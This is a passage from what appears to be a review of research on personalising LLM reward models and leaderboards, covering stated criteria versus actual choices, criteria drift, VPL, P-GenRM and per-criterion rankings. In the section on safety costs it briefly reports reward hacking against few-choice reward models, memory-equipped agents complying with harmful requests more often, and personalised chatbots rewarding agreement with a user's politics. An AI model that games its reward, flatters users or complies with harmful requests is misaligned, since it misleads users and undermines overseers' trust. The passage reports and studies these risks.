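For upvotes on Reddit stories, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792, which gives a share of 57%. Some of the full model's lead came from features unrelated to quality. Controlling for these lowered its AUC towards 0.73, which would raise the share to about 72%. Across whole fields, Spangher and colleagues put the share at 85% or more for code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% for humour, creative writing and peer review. When two annotators read texts that the full model scored much higher than the criteria did, they often noticed a twist or a novel idea but found it hard to describe these qualities any further.

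These figures are probably too optimistic for someone like Ana. Several algorithms searched for the criteria and refined their wording, whereas a user might write one sentence. The study also measured tastes that a group shares and did not separate purely personal tastes from noise.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well ordinary people's written instructions predict their choices. 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and part of their pay could depend on the agent's decisions. They then made 13 new choices, without being told that these would be used to score the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 65% of the new choices with no information about the person, 71% from the written instructions, and 74% from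 the 13 earlier choices. The instructions therefore improved accuracy by about two-thirds as much as the earlier choices did.

Better wording could recover most of the rest. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%. Its instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. But instructions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own. Participants were also poor judges of their own instructions. When they were asked which agent should act for them, only 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance.

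People could find it easier or harder to state their criteria for lotteries than for chatbot answers. Lotteries have only a few attributes, all numerical, which should make a rule easier to state. But most people have had more practice saying that a text is too long than describing their attitude to risk.

### Priorities and ratings in PRISM

Chen and colleagues came closer to the case of AI answers by reanalysing PRISM, whose participants had rated the importance of attributes such as creativity, factual accuracy and safety before talking to any model. If their choices matched these ratings, participants who rated creativity as more important should have favoured creative answers more.

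The result depended on how the researchers measured each attribute. When they used properties of the text, such as varied vocabulary for creativity, a higher stated priority raised the effect of the matching property by an average of only 0.09 rating points, and the true figure could be zero. They then used other participants' opinions of the model that had written the answer. The average effect was 0.93 points on that measure, and it disappeared when they paired each priority with the wrong attribute. People's priorities were related to their ratings, but through readers' impressions more than through easily counted features of the text.

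Length had the strongest association with ratings of all the text properties, but the survey had no question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight, even when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. The estimated length weight was about 3.1 points lower for someone who had asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations and never for longer ones, so that person would still be expected to favour the longer answer by roughly 2.5 points.

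Choosing the longer of two answers doesn't necessarily contradict a stated preference for brevity. Half of the answers in PRISM had 57 words or fewer, so the longer one could still be short. The automatic rules for finding requests about length also missed about four in five such requests. Even so, a general taste for brevity is a poor predictor of which of two answers someone will prefer.

Stated priorities didn't help predict choices either. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly, and none of four ways of adding the priorities detectably improved its accuracy. Adding people's concrete feedback raised accuracy by just 0.13 percentage points, but it was the only personal information whose estimated benefit was clearly above zero.

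*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with fiction and poetry. Sixty readers answered questions about their reading habits, their favourite genres and how much they valued qualities such as rich characters or a gripping plot. Each reader then picked the passage they preferred from each of 100 pairs. The survey answers contained some relevant information, but adding them to a reader's own choices did not reliably improve predictions. The passages were only 150 words long, which gave readers who care about plot little to judge.

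These surveys asked about broad qualities. A more specific criterion, such as "prefer answers under 100 words", might match people's choices better. Neither study tested a criterion-conditioned reward model on criteria that people had written for it.

### Criteria that change as people read

Even a sincere and well-worded criterion may change as people use it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool to build automatic checks of a language model's output on one task, extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers called *criteria drift*.

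Some participants added criteria when they met a kind of mistake they hadn't anticipated, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," a participant said. Two at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Participants also disagreed about what a rule against hashtags meant. For "#Nike", one wanted the tool to leave out Nike altogether, while another wanted it to keep the name and drop the symbol.

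The sample was small and the task technical, but later work has found similar changes elsewhere. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated their own conversations with language models, then again about 44 hours later. They revised some ratings after running the code or trying a recipe. People can therefore change their minds about whether an answer is "practical" once they have used it.

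In *Evalet* (2025), users rewrote criteria and added examples to correct an LLM judge's mistakes. The researchers then applied the new criteria to other outputs with the same problems. This is a sensible way to check whether people can correct a judge, but it doesn't test whether they would make the same choices themselves.

People's standards can also change without affecting which answer they prefer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examined 1.26 million LMArena votes between unchanged versions of language models. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose for individual voters, so newcomers with higher standards can't fully explain the increase. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat. A criterion with a fixed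 threshold, such as "detailed enough", may therefore go out of date sooner than a comparative one, such as "more detailed".

### "Concise but thorough"

Even if Ana knows her criteria, words them well and never changes them, they may not determine which answer she chooses. Suppose she asks for "concise but thorough" advice on renting her first flat. Answer A is more concise, covering four of the eight things she should check in 60 words, while Answer B is more thorough, covering all eight in 400 words.

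In the formula used earlier for priorities, with no general leaning towards either answer,

P(Ana picks A) = sigmoid(w_concise − w_thorough).

| Weight on conciseness | Weight on thoroughness | Chance that she picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |

Her request implies only that both weights are positive. The difference between two positive numbers can be anything, so her words are compatible with any probability between 0 and 1. A judge that picks A or B has in effect supplied the missing weights itself. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) calls this "silent value completion". It proposes checking what the stated criteria support by themselves and declaring any further assumptions.

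If a third answer covered all eight points in 50 words, it would beat both A and B under any positive weights. A list of criteria without weights can settle only cases like this, where one answer is better on every criterion, and such cases become rarer as the list grows. If each of K criteria were equally likely to favour either answer, independently of the others, all K would favour the same answer with probability 2 × (1/2)^K, which is 50% for two criteria and about 6% for five. Real criteria are often positively correlated, so agreement should be more common than this.

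Weights may not describe what Ana means either. She might insist on all eight points and care about length only when comparing complete answers. Then B wins however long it is. If she instead meant 150 words as a firm limit, A wins. A participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues similarly distinguished criteria that an output could fail from those it "must absolutely pass".

The criteria remain ambiguous even when a language model infers them from past choices. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) search for a short list of principles that lets an LLM judge reproduce recorded choices. They acknowledge that the list loses information, that other lists could fit the same choices, and that the judge may still have to interpret vague or contradictory principles. Ana could state an order of importance or a word limit. If she didn't, her choice between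 A and B would suggest which of the two weights is larger, and further choices would let a model estimate them.

### An experiment to settle the question

A direct test would have people write their criteria before seeing any answers, then choose between answers to their own everyday and creative requests. They would see the answers in random order, without the models' names. As in the lottery experiment, participants shouldn't know that their choices will be used to score a model, or they might choose to match what they wrote. The researchers would then run the same criterion-conditioned reward model with different inputs and compare its predictions with the participants' choices.

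| Criteria given to the model | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| None | How far general taste predicts the choices |
| Another participant's | Whether any reasonable-sounding criteria would help |
| The person's own | Whether they contain information about that person |
| The person's own, with weights | How much the missing weights matter |
| The person's own, revised after ten practice pairs | How much people learn about their criteria by reading |

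Participants should also judge some pairs again a few days later. If they made the same choice 68% of the time, as in the small retest described earlier, and were equally reliable on every pair, no model could predict more than about 80% of their choices. An increase in accuracy from 70% without criteria to 75% with them would then be half of the possible improvement.

To find out why a prediction failed, the researchers could ask both Ana and the model which answer was more concise and which more thorough. If their judgments differed, the model had applied her criterion differently from how she would. If both judged A more concise and she had still chosen B, something besides conciseness had determined her choice. These questions belong in a separate session, because a person's overall impression can influence their ratings on individual criteria, a *halo effect* that *JudgmentBench* (2026)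 lists among the weaknesses of scoring by rubric. Chen and colleagues propose a related experiment that would vary attributes such as length independently and ask people beforehand about both broad priorities and concrete preferences.

The experiment need not be very large. If 300 people made 20 choices each, and two versions of the model gave different verdicts on a quarter of the resulting 6,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be about 0.65 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person's choices are related. The experiment should therefore be able to detect a three-point advantage for people's own criteria over a stranger's. If a stranger's criteria worked just as well, any gain over the model without criteria would come from something other than knowledge of the individual.

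## Learning one person's priorities from their choices

Ana may not be able to explain why she prefers one answer to another, and even a clear criterion doesn't determine its own weight. A *personalised reward model* is trained on her past choices, or on other records about her, to score new answers as she would, so she doesn't have to explain her preferences. Developers have represented the user in such a model as weights on readable attributes, as a list of numbers with no stated meaning, or as a written profile.

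### Two users and three attributes

Users may agree on how two answers differ and still need different scores for them. Cao and colleagues had 19 LLM judges compare two answers about home workouts. All 19 found the same answer more specific, but they split eight to eleven on which was better.

Suppose Ana and Ben ask how to start running and read the same two answers, A and B. Both find A warmer and more concise, and B more thorough. As before, an attribute counts as +1 if A has more of it and −1 if B does.

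| Attribute | Which answer has more | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | A (+1) | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Warmth | A (+1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Thoroughness | B (−1) | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Weighted total | | 1.2 | −1.1 |

Ana picks A with probability sigmoid(1.2), or 77%, and Ben picks it with probability sigmoid(−1.1), or 25%.

A reward model has to infer a person's weights from their choices, and one choice provides little information. If Ana picks A, she may care about conciseness or warmth, or be indifferent to thoroughness. A second pair of equally thorough answers, one more concise and the other warmer, could separate the first two explanations. Ana would pick the concise one about 79% of the time. Each additional attribute adds a weight to estimate, so a model with many attributes needs many choices or a good initial guess.

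### Refitting the weights of a judge

Cao and colleagues used this kind of formula to change a judge's priorities without retraining it, a method they call *reweighting*. For each of their 17 sources, they kept the judge's attribute comparisons fixed, fitted 87 new weights to three-quarters of the labelled pairs, and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Without RM-Bench, a source whose labels were unusually easy to predict from differences in style, the average gain was 3.99 points instead of 5.49.

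The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the judge's own parameters. The researchers compared the two methods on four judges.

| Judge | Unchanged | Fine-tuned, 256 labels | Reweighted, 256 labels | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
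| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

With 256 labels per source, reweighting was more accurate than fine-tuning for every judge, likely because it only has to set 87 numbers. A label shows which answer won but not why, and fine-tuning has to choose among a huge number of possible changes to the model that could explain the result. With all the labels, fine-tuning was more accurate for three of the four judges, perhaps because it could learn patterns that fixed weights can't express, such as a preference for brevity in emails but not in tutorials.

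Cao and colleagues also tested whether it was enough to tell the judge which attributes matter. For each source, they added a rubric to the judge's instructions listing the six attributes with the largest weights. This improved all four judges, but reweighting the same six attributes did 1.8 to 2.8 points better for three of them and equally well for the fourth. Unlike reweighting, the rubric left the weight of each attribute up to the judge. Ordinary users would probably write less useful rubrics, since the researchers chose the six attributes using all the training labels.

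These experiments show that a judge's priorities can be adjusted separately from its perceptions, but not that the method works for one person. Each set of weights is fitted to a whole dataset, so it averages over everyone who labelled the data. Fitting weights for Ana the same way would take a lot of work. In a further test on three sources, accuracy kept improving noticeably up to 128 to 256 labels. The full method also needs 174 queries to the judge for every pair of answers, two for each attribute.

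### Weights for individual annotators

Movva and colleagues fitted weights to individuals, and reduced the work by personalising only the preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists. They chose this attribute because the annotators of Community Alignment differed most on it. They first fitted a general model to the half of the annotators who had labelled the least. For each of the others, they estimated a personal weight from between one and 16 conversations and tested it on that person's remaining conversations.

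The estimate starts from the average weight and moves away from it only as evidence accumulates. In symbols, the personal weight β minimises

−Σ log P(choice | β) + (β − β₀)² / 2s²,

where β₀ is the average weight and s represents how much people usually differ from it. The first term favours a weight that fits the person's choices, and the second favours one close to the average.

Suppose β₀ is −0.37 and s is 0.42, the values Movva and colleagues estimated for this attribute across annotators. Suppose also that someone always chooses paragraphs, in pairs where the two answers differ by one standard deviation on the attribute. If we ignore length, the model's estimate would change as follows.

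| Choices of paragraphs | Estimated weight | Predicted chance of choosing paragraphs next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.37 | 41% |
| 1 | −0.27 | 43% |
| 4 | −0.01 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.62 | 65% |

This caution limits the effect of a careless vote, but someone with an unusual taste has to express it several times before the prediction changes to match.

In the real data, the personal weight raised the AUC on held-out choices by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations. The gain was statistically reliable but small, as expected when only one attribute varied between users. It came faster when the researchers picked conversations whose answers differed most in format. A developer could do the same by showing new users a few pairs of answers that contrast paragraphs with lists.

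### A hidden variable for each user

Readable attributes can represent only the differences that researchers have named or found. Variational preference learning (VPL), the 2024 model by Poddar and colleagues described earlier, avoids this limit by learning during training what to include in its summary of the user, z. A language model first converts the user's earlier comparisons into lists of numbers. An encoder, a smaller network, then combines them into a bell curve over possible values of z, which should be wide when the choices reveal little about the user. The reward model scores new answers with a value of z drawn from this curve.

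The researchers train the encoder and the reward model together with the loss

−log P(chosen beats rejected | z) + λD.

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with z added. D measures how far the user's curve is from a standard bell curve, and λ sets the size of this penalty. Without the penalty, the encoder could give every user an arbitrary code and learn nothing that applies to new people.

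The first results came from two simulated users. One always chose the more helpful of two answers, according to scores in an existing dataset, and the other chose the more honest one. A VPL model built on GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of their choices, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The researchers had removed the pairs on which both users agreed, so a model that treated them alike could hardly beat 50%. With four types of user, VPL predicted 61.5% of choices and the Bradley–Terry model 53.5%.

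A system can also use the bell curve to decide what to ask a new user. Poddar and colleagues chose the comparisons they expected to reveal the most about z. In simulated control tasks, their system performed as well with these comparisons as with twice as many random ones.

Later work found that the hidden variable can stop carrying any information about the user, a failure called *posterior collapse*. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that a powerful reward model can predict many choices from the prompt and answers alone. If a user's choices are also few or noisy, the model may learn to ignore z and score each answer the same for everyone. In their tests, VPL separated users with different tastes in a toy dataset about pets, but mixed together simulated users who valued different qualities, such as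 helpfulness and honesty. Poddar and colleagues had seen clear clusters for two such types of user with GPT-2, so collapse seems to depend on the model and the setup.

Kim and Kim detect collapse by inventing an opposite for each user, someone who rejected every answer the user chose and chose every answer the user rejected. If the encoder works, the centre of the bell curve for the invented user, μ′, should point in roughly the opposite direction from the real user's centre, μ. If it has collapsed, the two are nearly the same. The researchers add this test to the training loss as

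½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)),

where cos is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and −1 for opposites. The term is therefore 1 when the encoder can't tell the two users apart and 0 when it represents them as opposites. With this and two changes to the architecture, the model collapsed less often and predicted preferences better. Real people are seldom exact opposites, since nearly everyone wants correct answers, but the invented users only have to teach the encoder which answer won.

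*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports a different failure. In two simulated control tasks, VPL's encoder began to output undefined values for z, which ruined the reward model's training.

### A written profile and rubric

A list of numbers is hard for Ana to inspect or correct. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) instead has a language model write a description of the user from their past choices, then adds it to the prompt of a judge or reward model. The description stays the same whatever the user asks next. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) have the reward model write a new description for every request.

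P-GenRM reads the request, the candidate answers, three of the user's past choices and any criteria the user has stated. It then writes a profile of the user, derives a rubric weighted for the request, and scores the answers. When one PRISM participant asked for music recommendations, a sample rubric gave 30 points out of 100 to helpfulness, 20 to factual accuracy, 15 to fluency, and 10 each to creativity, diversity and values. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, accuracy rose to 25 points, fluency rose to 20, and openness to philosophical discussion was added at 15.

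A user can read such a rubric, but the accompanying analysis doesn't always explain it. For the question about morality, the analysis noted that the person's rating for values had jumped to 30 and inferred a wish for a respectful tone. The rubric then gave values and tone a weight of 5.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained the model in three stages. It first learned to imitate analyses written by OpenAI's o3. It then wrote its own analyses, receiving one point for scoring the chosen answer higher and up to half a point for covering the user's known criteria, as judged by an LLM. The last stage used an increasing share of difficult pairs and rewarded only the correct choice.

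They tested P-GenRM on PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark from the *SynthesizeMe* paper. It contains choices by 131 LMArena users and 720 PRISM participants, filtered to favour requests where personal taste matters. All the models in the table were built on the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model | LMArena users | PRISM participants |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with no personal information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
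| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Bradley–Terry model, the same for everyone | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| SynthesizeMe with a fine-tuned reward model | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, combining 24 evaluations | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The third row is the important comparison because that model knows nothing about the user. VPL scored well below it, despite having access to past choices. P-GenRM beat it by 5.5 points on LMArena and 2.0 on PRISM, where the standard errors for each model were about two points and 0.6 points, respectively. A personalised model can therefore be worse than a good general one, and the best personalised model had a modest lead before it combined several evaluations.

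Some of P-GenRM's lead may come from generally better judgement, since it writes out its reasoning, unlike the Bradley–Terry model. Replacing the user's history with a stranger's would show how much of the lead depends on the user's own choices. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran a similar test, scoring answers using only the histories of eight similar users. Accuracy fell to 66.9% on LMArena and 57.7% on PRISM, so the user's own choices seem to matter.

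### A few choices per person

Most users will not label hundreds of pairs, so a personalised reward model has to work with very little. P-GenRM's accuracy on LMArena depended heavily on how many past choices it had:

| Past choices per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

With one or two choices, it was less accurate than the Bradley–Terry model that treats everyone alike. A system could reasonably use a general model until it has seen a third choice. Even three choices are weak evidence if people are as inconsistent as the small retest described earlier suggests. If each choice reflects a person's lasting taste 80% of the time, all three do so only 51% of the time.

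P-GenRM can also make up for this shortage by borrowing from similar users, much as online shops recommend what similar customers bought. It sorts users into 50 groups according to their inferred preferences. The best result in the earlier table came from averaging 16 evaluations based on the user's own history and adding the average of eight based on similar users. But 32 evaluations based on the user's history alone did almost as well, with 75.6% on LMArena and 67.7% on PRISM, so borrowing saved some computing but added little accuracy. When the number of similar users rose from eight to 16, accuracy dropped by more than three points on both datasets.

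Borrowing could also pull people with rare tastes towards the majority. Although groups in PRISM ranged from 18 to 930 comparisons, P-GenRM without borrowing was about as accurate when each group counted equally (65.2%) as when each comparison did (65.3%). Its accuracy in individual groups still ranged from 58% to 75%.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tried P-GenRM on unfamiliar users from LaMP-QA, a set of questions from the Stack Exchange sites. It ranked six language models by their answers, and its average correlation with a reference ranking was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a general model almost 30 times larger. This difference is little evidence of an advantage because, with only six models to rank, it equals the smallest possible change in one of the three rankings that make up the average.

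### When a user profile helps

Ma and colleagues also used LaMP-QA to build Personalized RewardBench, a different benchmark from PersonalRewardBench. Earlier researchers had derived the personal requirements behind each question from a longer account of what the person asking wanted to know. Personalized RewardBench pairs an answer written to meet these requirements with one written to avoid them. Human raters confirmed the difference, giving the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the requirements and the second about 1.5.

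Gemini 3 Flash got between 97.8% and 99.1% right, depending on the subject, when it had the actual requirements. Its best result with neither the requirements nor a user profile was 75.94%. The judge can evidently apply the requirements once it has them, so most of the remaining difficulty is working out what the person wants.

A profile of the user's earlier posts often didn't help with that. When Ma and colleagues gave each model up to ten of these posts, general reward models became less accurate, probably because they had never been trained on such material and old posts don't directly show what the user wants now. The researchers then trained a separate model to predict the user's requirements from the posts and gave those predictions to the reward models. This recovered the lost accuracy and often produced better results than using no profile.

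They also fine-tuned five kinds of personalised reward model with and without a summary of the user. Of the methods not yet described, GPO adds a module that learns from a few examples of a group's preferences, and PAL treats each user as a mixture of typical users. The table shows accuracy on the lifestyle questions.

| Method | 3B model, no profile | 3B model, with profile | 8B model, no profile | 8B model, with profile |
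|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 71.2% | 68.6% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| GPO | 65.1% | 67.4% | 66.5% | 66.6% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| PAL | 56.9% | 50.9% | 49.3% | 56.7% |
| SynthesizeMe | 70.1% | 67.6% | 58.3% | 58.7% |

Across all three subjects, the profile helped in 12 of 15 cases with the eight-billion-parameter model, but only 5 of 15 with the three-billion-parameter model. The best result in this table came from the smaller model without a profile. Ma and colleagues conclude that profiles contain useful information that models can't yet use reliably.

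The benchmark doesn't directly test learning from choices, because it has one question per user and no record of which answers that user preferred. The researchers therefore had to adapt methods such as VPL, which normally learn from several choices. The users who asked the questions also didn't pick the winning answers, a weakness the benchmark shares with the CRM's test.

Ma and colleagues' benchmark ranked six reward models in an order that only weakly matched their practical results, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The least accurate model on the benchmark came second in both practical tests. Ma and colleagues present the benchmark as a good guide to how useful a reward model will be in training, and its ranking did match the practical results better than PersonalRewardBench's did.

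### Costs for safety, privacy and variety

Training a reward model on one person's choices can make it worse at judging safety and reasoning, which matter to every user. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) took a reward model that was already good at judging both and fine-tuned it for individual users. On two of three datasets, the model became much better at predicting those users' choices but substantially worse at judging safety and reasoning. The paper calls this loss a "personalization tax". On the third dataset, which left little room for personalisation, neither its predictions nor its judgement of safety and reasoning changed much.

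A personal rubric can have a similar effect. Both sample rubrics from P-GenRM give safety a weight of 5 out of 100 and helpfulness a weight of 30. If each criterion is marked from 0 to 1, an answer that fails completely on safety loses 5 points but can gain 6 by scoring 0.2 higher on helpfulness. The low weight is an understandable inference, because none of the answers in this user's history had raised a safety problem. For the same reason, the user's past choices can't determine what should happen when an answer does raise one.

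*One Adapts to Any* (2026) suggests combining personal scores with a shared safety model that filters out unsafe answers, which would stop extra helpfulness from making up for a safety failure. The paper also warns that reward hacking may get worse, because a reward model based on a few choices has more errors for a language model to exploit. Chatbots that remember their users face a related risk. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that agents with harmless memories of a user complied with harmful requests more often than agents without memory, especially when the memories were detailed.

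Personalisation can also reinforce a user's views. Suppose Ben picks three answers that agree with his politics. A personalised reward model may learn to reward agreement, and the chatbot will show him more of it. His later choices will all be between answers that agree with him, so they can't reveal that he would sometimes have preferred a good counterargument. *One Adapts to Any* warns that a model trained only on a user's past feedback may amplify extreme preferences in this way.

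The data needed for personalisation are sensitive even when they look trivial. Gârbacea points out that a system could infer someone's politics, health or finances from their preferences about style and content. General reward models can pick up personal traits too. In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues found that their model had memorised patterns specific to annotators with no more than secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.

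*One Adapts to Any* recommends anonymising the data, storing less of it and deleting it sooner. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts VPL to federated learning, in which users' devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. This protects the original choices, but each user's hidden variable also describes that person and needs protection too.

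### Which preferences to personalise

Gârbacea's position paper argues generally for using personal preferences instead of pooled ones. She says people with minority tastes would get better answers while everyone else's stayed the same, and users would no longer have to keep explaining what they want. She responds to the objection that current chatbots satisfy most people by noting that users have never seen the personalised alternative, and that high average satisfaction can hide poorly served groups. She answers the objection that preferences are unstable by arguing that models should treat longer-lasting preferences, such as a preferred style, differently from shorter-lived ones.

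Gârbacea's claim that nobody would lose is too strong for current methods. It holds only if the personalised model is as good as the general one in every other respect, and the personalization tax and VPL's results on PersonalRewardBench show that it can be worse. She argues that pooling also manipulates people, by pushing them towards majority norms. That is a fair criticism of pooling, but a detailed profile of someone's weaknesses is still just as useful to a manipulator.

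She would limit personalisation, however. Systems could adapt style, tone, length, format and level of expertise, because these mainly affect the user. She would keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm others the same for everyone. She would allow personalisation on politically or morally charged topics, and in conversations with vulnerable people, only with safeguards. She also wants users to be able to see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and to still encounter views they don't share.

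Movva and colleagues' method gives developers a practical way to enforce such limits. They can list the attributes on which people differ, decide which are acceptable to personalise, and keep the weights of the others fixed. Someone could then get paragraphs instead of lists without also getting answers that lean towards their politics. This is harder with a hidden variable, because nobody knows in advance which tastes it will represent. The method does limit the possible gains, and Movva and colleagues acknowledge that less transparent methods may predict choices better.

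Style and substance will sometimes be hard to separate. A preference for answers without caveats is a matter of style in film recommendations, but in an answer about combining two medicines, the caveat may be the most important sentence.

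## Ranking language models for users who want different things

People choosing a language model may start with a public leaderboard, which has the same weakness as a general reward model because it gives each language model one score for all readers. Arena says its ratings are "shaped by all of our votes" and become more representative as visitors vote more. More votes make the average more precise, but if most voters like long answers, Ana will still find long-winded models near the top. Arena also offers style control, which adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting. It makes the same correction for every reader, but Ana wants length to count against a model.

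In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 LMArena votes that named a winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They found that 72% of these votes cancelled out against opposite votes on the same two models. They attribute this to conflicting groups of voters, especially speakers of different languages.

Cancellation alone doesn't show that voters fall into opposing groups. If 64 of 100 votes favour one model, the other 36 cancel 36 of those, so 72% of the votes cancel out. The voters could belong to opposing groups or could all be wavering, and they were also judging different prompts. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations, because the data don't identify voters.

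Their evidence on language is more direct. Rankings fitted to a single language or language family predicted that group's votes much better than the global ranking did. But the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and they accepted groups with as few as 50 votes. With so few votes and dozens of models to score, a ranking can match the votes closely by chance. Random groups of votes separated the models less clearly, so language probably matters, but only a test on new votes could show how much.

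Researchers have proposed two kinds of solution. One is to offer many rankings, so that readers can choose one that suits them. The other is to keep a single ranking but make sure every large group finds a model it likes near the top.

### A ranking for each criterion

The User-centric Subjective Leaderboard of Jia and colleagues recalculates its ranking for each user. To build it, they sorted subjective LMArena requests into 87 topics and took six real queries from each, for a total of 522. They collected answers in advance from 12 leading models of 2025 and from a baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash. A user picks topics and writes a criterion, such as "prefer concise answers". The CRM uses that criterion to compare each model's answers with the baseline's. A model's score is the share of these comparisons it wins.

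Ranking 12 models by comparing each with the baseline takes 12 × 522 = 6,264 verdicts, while comparing every model with every other would take 34,452.

In a case study, Jia and colleagues used the four-billion-parameter CRM to rank the models by four criteria. The table also shows a default ranking of the models from Skywork's general reward model.

| Model | Default | Concise | Detailed analysis | Step by step | Creative tone |
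|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| o3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 8 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 10 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| o1 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
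| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked last for detail and first for concision, and DeepSeek-R1's rankings were the reverse. When the criterion changed from detail to concision, Claude's win rate against the baseline rose from 33.7% to 70.7%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 80.3% to 25.5%.

Kendall's correlation, written τ, measures how far two rankings agree. To calculate it, take every pair of models and check whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

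τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exact opposites, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Twelve models make 66 pairs. The rankings for detail and concision put five pairs in the same order and 59 in opposite orders, and two pairs are tied. Subtracting 59 from 5 and dividing by 66 gives −0.82. The usual correction for ties changes this to −0.83, the figure Jia and colleagues report.

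The default ranking has a correlation of 0.43 with the ranking for detail and, calculated from the same table, −0.52 with the ranking for concision. If the CRM's ranking for concision is right, a random order would serve Ana better than the default one.

### What a reversed ranking shows

The reversal shows that the leaderboard order depends on the criterion, but not that users would agree with the order. A program that only counted words could produce an even stronger reversal. If it picked the longer answer for "detailed" and the shorter one for "concise", its two rankings would be exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. Users might still disagree with its ranking for concision, because a model that answered every request with "Yes" would come first.

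Jia and colleagues cite the CRM's high accuracy as a reason to trust the rankings, but that figure comes from criteria that GPT-4o wrote to fit the answers. The experiment proposed earlier, in which people write their own criteria before choosing, could also show whether their choices produce a similar ranking.

Some models' exact positions are also uncertain. A win rate based on 522 queries has a standard error of about two percentage points, so Claude's one-point lead over o4-mini for concision means little. A user who picks a single topic gets a ranking based on six queries, with a standard error of up to 20 points. Personalizing the leaderboard by topic therefore makes it less reliable, unless the user chooses broad areas or Jia and colleagues add more queries.

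### Rankings by topic and by prompt

*Who Defines "Best"?* lets users change which requests count towards a ranking without changing the votes themselves. The researchers sorted 135,634 LMArena votes on 53 models into eight broad areas, 53 categories and 400 narrower topics. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, so the general ranking gives a lot of weight to what software developers need.

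The ranking of models for home maintenance had a correlation of over 0.93 with the overall ranking, compared with only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

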